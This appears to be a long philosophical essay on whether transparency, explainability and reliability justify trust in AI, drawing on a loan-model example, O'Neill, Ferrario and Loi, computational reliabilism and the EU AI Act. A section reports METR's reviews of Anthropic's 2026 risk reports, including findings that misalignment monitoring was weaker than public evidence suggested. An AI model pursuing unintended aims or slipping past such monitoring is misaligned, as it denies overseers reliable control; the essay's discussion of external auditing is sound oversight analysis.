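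Researchers often take the link between transparency and trustworthiness for granted. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from AIES and FAccT, two conferences on the ethics of AI, and compared them with a list of dimensions of trustworthiness from the International Organization for Standardization. Transparency was the most common dimension, appearing in 21 papers, while reliability appeared in only three. This is weak evidence that transparency belongs in the definition of trustworthiness, because FAccT stands for "Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency", and people who submit papers there are likely to be interested in transparency already. Researchers also disagree about the definition. The review found a "fundamental tension" between papers that base trustworthiness on being able to interpret a system and papers that base it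 on demonstrated reliability, regardless of how the system works inside.

### Openness as evidence

When a lender publishes its rule, an applicant can learn from both the rule's contents and the lender's decision to publish it. The contents can be a reason for or against trust. The lender's records might show that the rule is right about 93% of applicants, or that it treats returning parents badly.

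A lender's decision to publish its rules is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy lenders publish more often than others do. Suppose there are 1,000 lenders and half of them deserve trust. If 60% of the trustworthy lenders publish and 20% of the others do, then 300 trustworthy lenders and 100 untrustworthy ones have published. An applicant who knows only that a lender has published can put the chance that it is trustworthy at 300/400, or 75%. If a new law requires every lender to publish, that chance falls to 50%, because publishing no longer distinguishes trustworthy lenders from the rest. The law may still be worth having for what the disclosures contain, but applicants can no longer learn anything from a lender's decision to publish.

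Ferrario and Loi set a stricter test for the claim that explanations foster trust. On their account, to trust something is to rely on it with little or no monitoring. They distinguish three forms of trust in doctors who use AI to help with diagnosis. A doctor who stops checking the system's output without a view on whether it is trustworthy has "simple" trust. A doctor who believes it is trustworthy has "reflective" trust, even if they still check everything. A doctor who believes it is trustworthy and also stops checking has "paradigmatic" trust. Explanations foster trust in the AI if and only if they justify the belief that it is trustworthy, help to cause that belief, and thereby lead the doctor to monitor it less.

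They think that explanations fail this test when the doctor is the one trusting the system. An explanation of a diagnosis doesn't show how often the system is right, and doctors can learn that from tests without explanations. A doctor who studies an explanation before accepting a diagnosis is also monitoring the system, which on this account is the opposite of trusting it.

The newsgroup classifier described earlier complicates part of this argument. It was right on 94% of its test examples, but an explanation revealed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting". Explanations can therefore provide evidence about reliability that a test has missed. Ferrario and Loi could answer that a better test, using posts from other sources, would have found the same fault, and that the explanation gave people a reason to check the classifier more, not less. Both answers are fair, but testers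 need to know which better test to run, and they may learn that from an explanation.

The point about monitoring depends heavily on how Ferrario and Loi define trust. If a doctor uses explanations to rightly reject one diagnosis and rightly accept the next, the doctor's trust has become better placed, even though the doctor checks no less than before. Their definition does not count this as an increase in trust, but it may still be what we want from explanations.

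### Openness as a cause

Jacovi and Miller think an explanation can make a model more trustworthy. They imagine a model that is no more accurate than a coin toss, but whose errors follow a pattern that an explanation can reveal. For example, it might score loan applicants accurately in some groups but not in others.

Suppose a model gets 450 of 500 loan applications right for people with salaries, but only 50 of 500 right for self-employed people. Overall, it is right half the time. A loan officer who learns of this pattern can follow the model's advice for salaried applicants and do the opposite for the self-employed, and will then be right in 900 of the 1,000 cases. The officer now has good reason to depend on the model, even though its overall accuracy made it seem worthless.

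Ferrario and Loi object that only the officer's use of the model has improved, not the model's accuracy. They therefore distinguish between trusting an AI system and trusting the pair formed by the system and its user, which they call the "AI-user dyad". Their example is a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI system about whether a patient's skin lesion is cancerous. The system is, on average, more accurate than doctors with this dermatologist's experience, so overruling it seems risky. But an explanation then shows that the parts of the image that most influenced the system are far from the lesion, which gives the dermatologist good reason to ignore the system in this case.

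If explanations regularly help doctors catch errors in this way, the doctor and the system together become more reliable, and patients have better grounds for trusting them. This leads to what Ferrario and Loi call an apparent paradox: members of the public can trust AI only if they can trust its users not to trust it completely. Cheon (2025) also distinguishes the people who receive decisions from those who make them, arguing that explicability supports warranted trust among recipients and autonomy among decision-makers.

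Ferrario and Loi's argument about the dyad is persuasive, but it concerns only what could happen. As they acknowledge, researchers still need to measure whether doctors make better decisions with explanations than without them. An explanation could also make the dyad less reliable by persuading a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis.

Openness can also improve an AI system by letting people find faults that its developers then repair. Ferrario and Loi accept this but consider the contribution to trust indirect. Once engineers have used explanations to debug a diagnostic system, the improved system's reliability justifies a doctor's trust, and the doctor need not know how the engineers found the bugs. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* argues more generally that even people who care only about outcomes should favour explainability for many current systems.

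Outsiders may be able to find a fault in a system from its results, even if the model itself is secret. *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (von Eschenbach, 2021) discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts and probation offices in the United States have used to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk much more often than white defendants. To find errors of this kind, reporters need the tool's ratings and a record of what the defendants later did, but not its formula. Later researchers questioned ProPublica's conclusions about racial bias and pointed to other serious concerns that, von Eschenbach notes, remain hidden because the tool lacks transparency. Outsiders can therefore start an investigation with a record of results, but they cannot finish it without access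 to the system.

A lender may also behave better because it expects people to look. This works only if someone does look, recognises misconduct and can penalise the lender for it. A regulator with the right to inspect the network in private could deter the lender without full publication. Publication can also make a rule worse. If applicants know that three years in a job earns a point, some will stay in a job they would otherwise have left, and length of employment may then become a weaker predictor of repayment.

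Openness can therefore contribute to trustworthiness, sometimes significantly. But it works over time and through other people, so publishing its rule does not immediately make a lender more trustworthy.

### Does trust need transparency anyway?

Von Eschenbach holds that transparency is "a necessary condition for trust". The argument is that we can rely on people if they are competent, but to trust them we also need good reason to believe that they will act on our behalf, which depends on how and why they act as well as on what they achieve. An investment broker might earn a client a good return by buying shares in fossil fuel companies, while knowing that the client is strongly committed to fighting climate change. The client may justifiably feel betrayed despite the profit. Von Eschenbach concludes that we cannot be sure others will act on our behalf without some insight into how and why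 they act. A black box may be reliable, but it does not give us that insight.

The broker example shows why good results are not enough for trust. Similarly, the secret network might judge 930 applicants correctly by using postcodes, which many of those applicants would consider unfair. But the client could discover the fossil fuel shares from a list of investments, without knowing the broker's reasoning. The client could also have required a written agreement ruling out such shares and paid an auditor to check. Von Eschenbach's argument shows that trust needs evidence about means and motives, but it needs a further premise to show that this evidence must come from transparency.

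Von Eschenbach also limits the kind of transparency that is necessary. We need the reasons for a particular decision, in terms we can understand, which is closer to comprehensibility than to openness. A complete description of a neural network would be as little help in deciding whether to trust it as a complete description of a brain would be in deciding whether to trust a person. Even the reasons for a decision are too technical for many people, so von Eschenbach turns to the wider system of people and technology, in which a patient trusts a doctor, who trusts a technician, who can presumably understand explanations of the AI. This is a considerable concession, because the AI may remain opaque to the patient as long as someone else in the chain understands it.

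In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) restricts the claim further by distinguishing between kinds of trust. Baron holds that explainability is not necessary for the kinds of trust that are appropriate for AI, though it is plausibly necessary for some kinds that are not.

In *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an episode of the radio programme Philosopher's Zone, Baron distinguishes moderate kinds of trust from stronger ones. The moderate kinds include relying on something without constantly questioning it, and giving it the authority to make decisions for us, as people do when they give a lawyer power of attorney. A good record can be reason enough for either, as it is with most of the technology people own. The stronger kinds require good will or moral commitment. If I trust a friend in this sense to look after my cat, I expect the friend to feel some obligation to do it, so I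 need to understand why the friend acts. Baron thinks it would be a mistake to trust present AI systems in this way, since they are unlikely to have the mental life that moral commitment requires.

Baron and von Eschenbach reach different conclusions, but both think that trust in the moral sense requires some understanding of why the trusted party acts, and both look to the people around an AI system for someone to trust in that sense. They disagree mainly about whether a good record can be enough for trust in the AI itself. The philosopher Ning Fan has replied to Baron that the opacity of unexplainable systems disqualifies them as objects of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, considers Baron's case stronger than Fan allows, and Mitchell argues for the modest conclusion that opacity alone should not entirely prevent us from trusting AI.

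### Can an AI system be trustworthy, or only reliable?

If only beings with good will or commitments can be trustworthy, then a loan model can at most be reliable. Openness about the model could still provide evidence of its reliability or help engineers improve it, but it could not reveal honesty or commitment, because the model has neither. Demands for openness about motives should then go to the lender. An applicant might ask who chose the threshold, whether the lender knew that the job rule disadvantaged parents, and what it did when it found out.

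Jacovi and Miller use a less demanding standard, by which a model is trustworthy if it is capable of keeping to a given contract. An AI system can easily meet this standard. Transparency then matters if the contract requires it, or if it helps the model or its users meet another part of the contract, such as accuracy. If an AI system had real commitments of its own, we would have to ask why it acted, as we do with the friend who looks after the cat, and transparency about its reasons would matter much more than it does for a scorecard.

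Some philosophers resist limiting trust to agents. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) argues that some prominent arguments for this limit are not decisive, and that the limit also restricts our ability to distrust machines. That restriction matters because distrust is more than a lack of trust. For Jacovi and Miller, a person who distrusts a model refuses to be vulnerable to it because they believe it may not act in their interest. A loan applicant who distrusts a lender's model may not know whether the model is unreliable or the lender is dishonest, and "I don't trust it" covers both.

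Even if we place our trust in people, we still have to decide how much they need to understand about the AI. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that science depends on trust between scientists, that an AI program is not a suitable object of such trust, and that scientists cannot take appropriate responsibility for a program whose workings are opaque. On this view, someone must be able to explain, on request, the criteria behind an individual classification. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that science needs trust between people but denies that opacity prevents them from taking responsibility, and argues that Koskinen overlooks similarities between human and AI opacity.

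How much a lender needs to know about how its neural network reaches decisions probably depends on what the lender has taken responsibility for. Its staff can test the network, correct a mistyped income and compensate an applicant for a mistake without being able to explain each decision. But if the lender has promised to ignore postcodes, it needs a way to find out whether the network uses them, or uses other information that reveals where applicants live.

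## Who has to understand published information before it can support trust?

A loan applicant can benefit from information about a lender's model without understanding it, as long as the applicant has good reason to trust someone who does understand it and has checked it. For example, an applicant could not tell from a neural network's weights whether it uses postcodes, but an auditor might. The applicant then depends on the auditor as well as the lender, which is an improvement only if the applicant can judge the auditor more easily than the network.

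### O'Neill's argument against relying on openness

In 2002, British schools, hospitals and government departments were publishing more league tables, targets and minutes than ever, yet pollsters kept reporting that people trusted them less. O'Neill, in that year's BBC Reith Lectures, took this as a reason to doubt that openness produces trust. The polls are weak evidence for this. Institutions may publish more because people already distrust them, and O'Neill herself doubted that trust had fallen, since people who said they distrusted hospital consultants still wanted their operations and were annoyed by delays.

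Her main argument does not depend on the polls and starts from the claim that deception, rather than secrecy, undermines trust. Deceivers intend to mislead, unlike a passer-by who gives a stranger wrong directions in good faith. Publication ends secrecy but does not prevent deception, because a lender willing to lie can publish false information.

O'Neill adds that some of our clearest examples of trust involve little disclosure. Close relatives trust one another without giving full accounts of their finances or love lives, and they don't tell outsiders what they know. Patients confide in doctors and would object if the doctors told anyone else. These examples show that people can trust each other without disclosing everything to everyone, but not that they can trust without information, because relatives have had years to observe one another and a patient can ask the doctor questions. Someone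 applying to an online lender has had neither opportunity.

Openness can also make matters worse. A lot of unsorted information, some of it wrong, makes people more uncertain unless somebody sorts it, and then they have to trust whoever does the sorting. People who know that the public will read their words may "massage the truth", for example by writing bland references. If a law made lenders publish their officers' notes on every refusal, an officer who now writes "the business plan makes no sense" might start writing "did not meet our criteria".

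O'Neill probably overstates the point when she says that transparency does nothing to reduce deception unless there has already been deception, since the prospect of inspection can deter a lender from lying. But she allows that some ways of increasing transparency may reduce deception indirectly, and she is criticizing indiscriminate transparency.

On her account, people need to be able to trace a specific claim to a particular source and check it. Socrates published nothing because readers cannot question a text that travels without its author. Some claims are still easy to check. We can test a weather forecast by waiting until tomorrow, and a supermarket's advertised price by going to the shop. Parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child have a much harder task. Counting sources does not help either, since reading extra copies of a newspaper does not make its stories more credible. If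 ten comparison websites repeat a lender's statement that its model is right about 93% of applicants, the applicant still has only the lender's word for it. The applicant would learn more if someone could ask the lender how it got the figure.

### Intelligent openness

A decade later O'Neill sat on the working group for *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), a report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The report argued that scientists need to do more than publish more data, and proposed a standard of "intelligent openness" with four requirements. The standard concerns scientific data, but it also fits a lender's letter to a refused applicant. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that their credit history is too short, that the model ignores postcodes and that it is correct for 93% of applicants.

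| Requirement | What it means | Does the letter meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible | People can find and obtain the information | Yes, the applicant has the letter |
| Intelligible | People who want to examine the information can understand it | Yes, the letter is in plain words |
| Assessable | People can judge how reliable the information is and how competent its authors are | No, the lender gives no evidence and lets nobody repeat its tests |
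| Usable | Others can put the information to use | Partly. The applicant can build up a longer credit history, but a researcher has no data to work with |

Transparency, in the sense of availability, corresponds to the requirement that information be accessible, and comprehensibility to the requirement that it be intelligible. The letter does well on both. But if the network does use postcodes, part of the letter is false, and its clarity may only make the applicant more likely to believe it. The letter lacks assessability, which would let somebody discover the falsehood.

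Assessability is more than a high degree of comprehensibility, because people can sometimes check a claim without understanding what lies behind it. If the lender promises to approve anyone whose card balance falls below £500, the applicant can test the promise by paying off the card and applying again. Another applicant, with a degree in statistics, might fully understand the lender's description of how it tested the model but have no way of knowing whether the test took place.

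The Royal Society did not expect everyone to examine all the evidence, even though "take nobody's word for it" is a principle of scientific enquiry. An immunologist probably has a poor understanding of cosmology, and most citizens have to judge scientists by their practices and standards instead. Making data intelligible and assessable to non-specialists takes far more effort than sharing it with colleagues, so the Society suggested concentrating on the data most relevant to the public. It also accepted limits on openness to protect commercial value, privacy, safety and security.

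### Letting someone else do the understanding

O'Neill recommends that institutions account for themselves to people who have enough time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it. We already do something like this when we rely on a surgeon to explain an operation or ask a colleague who knows about cars which one to buy. The chain described earlier, in which a patient trusts a doctor who trusts a technician, works the same way.

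People who rely on others to check published information still have to trust the checkers. Onora O'Neill writes, "Auditors scrutinise accounts (but are they trustworthy?)", and asks the same about examiners and the police. An auditor's approval is much less informative if the auditor is untrustworthy. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 lenders deserve trust, and that a careful auditor approves 95% of those and 20% of the rest. Of the 575 approved lenders, 475 deserve trust, or about 83%. Now suppose that the auditor depends on lenders for its fees and approves 80% of the untrustworthy ones, while still approving 95% of the trustworthy ones. Then 475 of the 875 approved lenders deserve trust, or about 54%, which is hardly better than picking a lender at random.

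To make good use of the seal, an applicant doesn't need to understand neural networks but does need to know something about the auditor, such as who pays it, what it examined, and whether it has ever refused a lender its seal. Ordinary people have some chance of finding this out themselves or from a newspaper. This information is also useful to every applicant, while an explanation of a single refusal helps only the person who was refused.

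Relying on an auditor raises the question of who checks the auditor, and who checks that checker. O'Neill thinks this question has no complete answer. But the chain of checks can be useful even if nobody in it is beyond suspicion. Two auditors paid by different people are less likely to hide a fault than one auditor working alone. Lenders' results also become known eventually, and an auditor that keeps approving lenders who turn out to be crooked will find it harder to sell its approval.

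### Does answering to outsiders make experts worse?

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen drew a gloomier conclusion from O'Neill's criticism in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022). O'Neill worried that experts who have to justify themselves in public will hide their real reasons and invent others. Nguyen thinks they may instead stop acting on their real reasons. Experts often act on considerations that only people with their training can appreciate. If they must explain every decision to outsiders, they come under pressure to make only decisions that outsiders can be brought to understand.

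A loan officer who has lent to restaurants for twenty years might sense trouble in the way an applicant talks about suppliers. If her employer starts requiring a reason that any member of the public would accept, she might refuse the loan on her hunch and write "low income" on the form, which is the deception O'Neill feared. Or she might stop listening to how people talk about suppliers and go by income instead. Her form would then be honest, but she would be a worse judge of restaurants.

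Nguyen makes a similar argument about communities, whose members may share an understanding that is hard to explain to people without their background. In both cases, transparency resembles surveillance because people who know outsiders are watching change how they think as well as what they say.

One reply is that transparency should drive out some expert reasons. The officer's sense of trouble might be a reaction to the applicant's accent, and she may be no better able than anyone else to notice this. Having to put her reasons into words could expose the prejudice. Nguyen accepts that transparency roots out corruption, and presents the problem as a conflict between two things we need. How much transparency to demand then depends on whether corruption or the loss of skill is the greater danger in each case.

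Another reply is that the officer could explain herself instead to other experienced lenders, who would recognise a good reason about suppliers. This is close to O'Neill's own proposal, and it avoids much of the distortion. But colleagues may share the officer's prejudices, so a panel of only lenders might approve decisions that an outsider would question.

The employer could also ignore the loan officer's reasons and measure how many of her borrowers repay. That leaves her free to use her skill, but targets create their own distortions. O'Neill describes hospitals that have reason to favour the procedures that shorten waiting lists fastest, and schools that have reason to choose an easier exam board. A loan officer whose pay depends on a low default rate can keep it low by refusing everyone who looks at all risky.

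Nguyen's objection is about how people respond when asked for their reasons, so it applies to a loan model only indirectly, through the people who choose it. A bank that has to justify each refusal to the applicant may replace an accurate network with a cruder scorecard because the scorecard is easier to defend.

### An auditor who saw more than the public

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of the AI company Anthropic's assessments of the dangers of its own models. One of these was Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some material removed. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on ai.rud.is reports that the public version is 186 pages long and that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

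In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's low risk rating for METR in October, using the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

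The withheld examples changed the reviewers' view of a safeguard, although the reviewers still agreed with the overall rating. A member of the public who understood every sentence of the published report would probably have overrated the monitoring. Clearer writing could not have corrected this, because the report left out the relevant examples.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, so they could judge the company's account of its monitoring but not the monitoring itself. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that none of their conclusions changed while the company checked the text.

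In March, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic showed the reviewers five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen of their questions. This is much closer to the active checking that O'Neill recommends. Evidence from outside a report can also help the company. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February assessment of the risks from AI that automates research, it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but other evidence persuaded it to agree.

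METR gained much wider access later in the year. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public August report, Anthropic had said the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

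Anthropic's public statement was easy to understand and correct on its central estimate. But readers could not tell from it whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference could matter for safety. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

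Most of the evidence behind METR's wider conclusions remains private. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore understand the conclusions and know roughly what is missing, but they must trust METR about the rest. The Royal Society's limits on openness would allow secrecy for reasons like Anthropic's, but METR can judge far better than its readers whether all of these redactions were necessary.

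Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's assurances are not enough. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It refuses cash from those companies but accepts free use of their models for research. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access. The essay is a polemic, and Gyges admits to being unable to prove one of its suspicions about funding. METR's October review is some evidence against this argument, because it criticised Anthropic's reasoning even though Anthropic could have blocked publication.

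The point about access is harder to answer. An auditor who could lose future access has a reason to soften its criticism, and readers never see what it decided to leave out. A second team with no ties to Anthropic could reduce the problem by reading the same documents and publishing its own conclusions. Readers would still not see the evidence, but they could compare the two teams' conclusions.

### How European law chooses the audience

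The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires that different people receive different kinds of information. It classifies most systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and it distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. If a software company sells a credit model to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, such as the bank, "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also supply instructions with information that is "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers", including the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may create risks. The article gives the loan applicant no direct rights, and a provider could satisfy it with instructions that only a trained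 credit analyst would understand.

Article 86 covers the applicant. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The refused applicant would ask the bank, not the software company, and would not be entitled to the model's parameters. (Whether people have a moral right to such an explanation is a separate question.)

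Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles were to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The current text of Article 113 shows whether the dates for either article have changed.

Neither article lets the applicant check whether the bank's explanation is true. Under the Act, the provider of a credit-scoring system assesses whether the system meets the requirements, without an outside body. Public authorities can later demand the documentation and, under stricter conditions, the source code. An applicant's confidence in a clear explanation should therefore depend partly on whether the authorities ever use these powers.

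The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the same problem in February 2025 under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the firm believed an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which would decide how much the customer could see.

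## Can trust be justified without understanding?

The court gave the Austrian customer a right to an explanation of her credit assessment, but she might have had good reason to trust the assessment without one. People often trust things that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they have long prescribed lithium to steady patients' moods although they are still unsure why it helps.

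### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued against requiring AI in medicine to be explainable, using aspirin and lithium as examples, as Buijsman recounts in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (2023). Medicine has only a partial knowledge of what causes many diseases, so doctors already make decisions they cannot fully explain. The best justification for a treatment is a randomised trial, in which researchers give the treatment to some patients, chosen by chance, and compare them with the others. London thinks we should judge AI systems by the same kind of evidence. If a hospital replaces an accurate system with a less accurate one that its doctors can understand, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have tests they don't need.

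A plausible explanation can even do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because their theory of the disease implied that this would stop the cancer from returning. The theory was easy to understand, but clinical trials eventually showed that it was false.

Buijsman replies that London is wrong to compare AI with a drug like lithium, because a doctor chooses the drug, whereas a diagnostic AI makes part of the choice. We usually expect people to have reasons for their choices. A doctor who cannot say how lithium works can still say that she prescribed it because it has helped patients with similar symptoms and trials support it.

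This distinction is fair, but it doesn't refute London. A doctor who follows an AI system can also say that it has been right about similar patients and that trials support it. But she can't say which facts about this patient led the system to its diagnosis. Buijsman allows that we may trust doctors, too, more for their record than for their reasons.

Another objection is that trials tell us less about AI systems than about drugs. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate, quotes critics who point out that the results of a drug trial often hold elsewhere, while a machine-learning model may do much worse in another hospital in the same city. *Stop comparing spells* adds that black boxes fail silently, so people may not notice until a patient is harmed.

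A defender of London's view can answer that hospitals should retest a system wherever they install it and keep testing it. This works well if the hospital soon finds out whether each diagnosis was right. But a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and it usually never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the lender starts serving a new group of customers, knowing what the model relies on may be its only early warning that the predictions are unreliable for them.

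### What makes an opaque system reliable?

London's argument fits reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of knowledge. Under this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, but you can't expect the same of an unreliable machine that made one good cup by luck.

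In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this theory to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. They start from the problem, raised by Humphreys, that no human can follow every step of a large simulation. They argue that scientists can still be justified in believing its results if it is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability has to come from outside the simulation, since nobody can get it by inspecting the steps.

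Ordinary reliabilism does not require people to know that the process behind their belief is reliable. A child who learns from a textbook that 2 + 2 = 4 is justified if the textbook is in fact reliable, even if the child has never wondered whether it is. Durán and Formanek consider this too lenient for science. In their view, a researcher can believe a simulation's results without having checked its steps, but a researcher who thinks a testing method shows that the simulation is reliable must have reasons for trusting that method. Those reasons may need support too, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

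This extra requirement rules out trust that is right only by luck. If loan applicants know that independent testers have found a lender's network reliable, they have a reason to trust it, even if neither they nor the testers can follow its calculations.

Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence for reliability:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that the results match measurements of the real world.
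- Robustness analysis, which checks whether very different models give the same result. Epidemiologists have compared two simulations of flu in Italy, for instance, one of which represented the population person by person while the other divided it into cells on a map.
- The record of earlier successes and failures in building such programs.
- Expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek think is rather weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

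Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the theory to AI in medicine. They imagine a system called dose-AI, which calculates how much chemotherapy a patient needs. Medical staff are justified in trusting the dose if dose-AI is reliable, even though none of them could reconstruct the calculation.

In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) sort the evidence for reliability, which they call reliability indicators, into three groups. The first covers technical performance, which includes accuracy, how the developers collected their data, and whether their tests suited the system's purpose. The second covers how well the system draws on established science. The third covers what happens when other researchers dispute the system's results, try to replicate them, or submit them to a regulator.

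The main example is a BenevolentAI system that searches medical research for possible drugs. It identified baricitinib as a drug that might help against the effects of COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in certain patients, and BenevolentAI's team then urged caution for those patients. The critics needed to know about baricitinib but not how the AI had found it.

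Reliability in this sense requires more than a high test score. In 2016 two researchers presented a neural network that classified people as criminals or non-criminals from photographs of their faces, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. Durán argues in *Beyond transparency* (2025) that computational reliabilism would count this network as unreliable, whereas transparency would justify believing its output. Buijsman explains that the network counts as unreliable because expert knowledge does not support the idea that facial structure indicates criminality.

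Durán is right about the network but underestimates the value of transparency. If an explanation revealed that the network had classified someone as a criminal because of the curve of their mouth, any criminologist would have a good reason to reject the result. The experts could reject this network without an explanation only because they already knew that it used faces. Nobody knew that the newsgroup classifier depended on the word "Posting" until LIME revealed it. Experts can therefore judge some systems only if they know roughly what the systems rely on. This is a kind of understanding, though it requires far less than following every step.

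Durán and Jongsma seem to accept part of this point. They say computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency, but they also call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" to establish that a black box is reliable. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the second seems too strong for an AI system that, like aspirin, has passed every relevant test. More plausibly, transparency is one indicator of reliability among others, and its importance depends on how good the other evidence is.

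### Objections to relying on reliability

One of the two objections that Durán and Pozzi themselves raise to computational reliabilism concerns rare failures. A system might diagnose cancer as well as oncologists do, but tell one patient with cancer that they are healthy. The system is still reliable according to the theory, but it is unclear whether doctors may go on trusting it as before.

A single mistake does not seem enough reason to stop. Human doctors make mistakes too, and Peters points out that even entirely human science can't avoid uncertainty, because anyone who generalises from evidence may be wrong. But the doctors need to know whether this mistake was a one-off or the first sign of a fault that affects, say, every patient whose scan came from a certain machine. They cannot tell from one failure in an otherwise good record. They could look for similar cases and wait for more,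 or find out why the system failed, which might be much quicker.

The other objection is that evaluators rarely have all the relevant evidence, so the few indicators they do have count for too much. Durán and Pozzi call this "the tyranny of the few". A lender might know only that its network did well on last year's applications and that a respected engineer built it. Nobody has worked out how many indicators are enough.

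An overall record can also hide differences between groups, as it did for the model that judged salaried applicants well and self-employed ones badly. A self-employed restaurant owner also belongs to the much smaller group of restaurant owners, for whom the lender may have no figures. She therefore cannot tell from the overall record how far to trust her own result. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism, and it also affects people who rely on doctors or weather forecasts.

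Defenders of computational reliabilism also argue against explanations. When a second program explains a black box, people need some reason to believe the explanation. Durán and Jongsma think the second program is itself opaque, so people would need a third program to explain it, and so on without end. In their view, the first explanation gives people only an attractive picture and a feeling of having understood.

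Buijsman thinks this argument confuses two problems. The first is that the explaining program may be opaque, though often it isn't, since many such programs are fairly simple. The second is that people may be unsure whether its explanations are faithful, though they can sometimes check this directly. Suppose the program reports that the lender's network would have approved an application if the applicant had earned £200 more a month. Anyone with access to the network can check this by changing the income and running the application again. They don't need a third program to confirm the report, although it doesn't reveal everything about how the network works. Computational reliabilism also faces a regress, because its chain of reasons for trusting a testing method is unfinished, so the threat of a regress doesn't favour either side.

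### Accurate systems and worse decisions

A person can be justified in believing an AI system's prediction and still not know what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a system that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in a premature baby. Doctors who all accept the prediction would still disagree about how to act on it. Some would give antibiotics at once to be safe, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

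In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) asks whether people should use an opaque system for important decisions, leaving aside whether they can justifiably believe it. London and others say they should if it leads to better outcomes. Buijsman replies that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because people usually make the final decision and may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

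One of Buijsman's examples is a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, who asked people whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer from an AI system that was 86% accurate, and could then change their own. They earned extra money for correct answers. Buijsman reports that people were right 55.5% of the time without the AI and 53.9% with it. He attributes this to participants keeping their original answer 72% of the time when they disagreed with the AI.

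Stubbornness can explain why the AI helped less than it could have, but not why accuracy fell. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, the AI would have been right and the person wrong on about 38% of the reviews, and the person right and the AI wrong on about 8%. People who changed their minds in 28% of disagreements, without any idea who was right, would have gained about 28% of the difference between these figures, raising their accuracy from 55.5% to about 64%. The fall in accuracy was also only 1.6 percentage points, so the experiment is better evidence that people can fail to use good advice than that good advice harms them.

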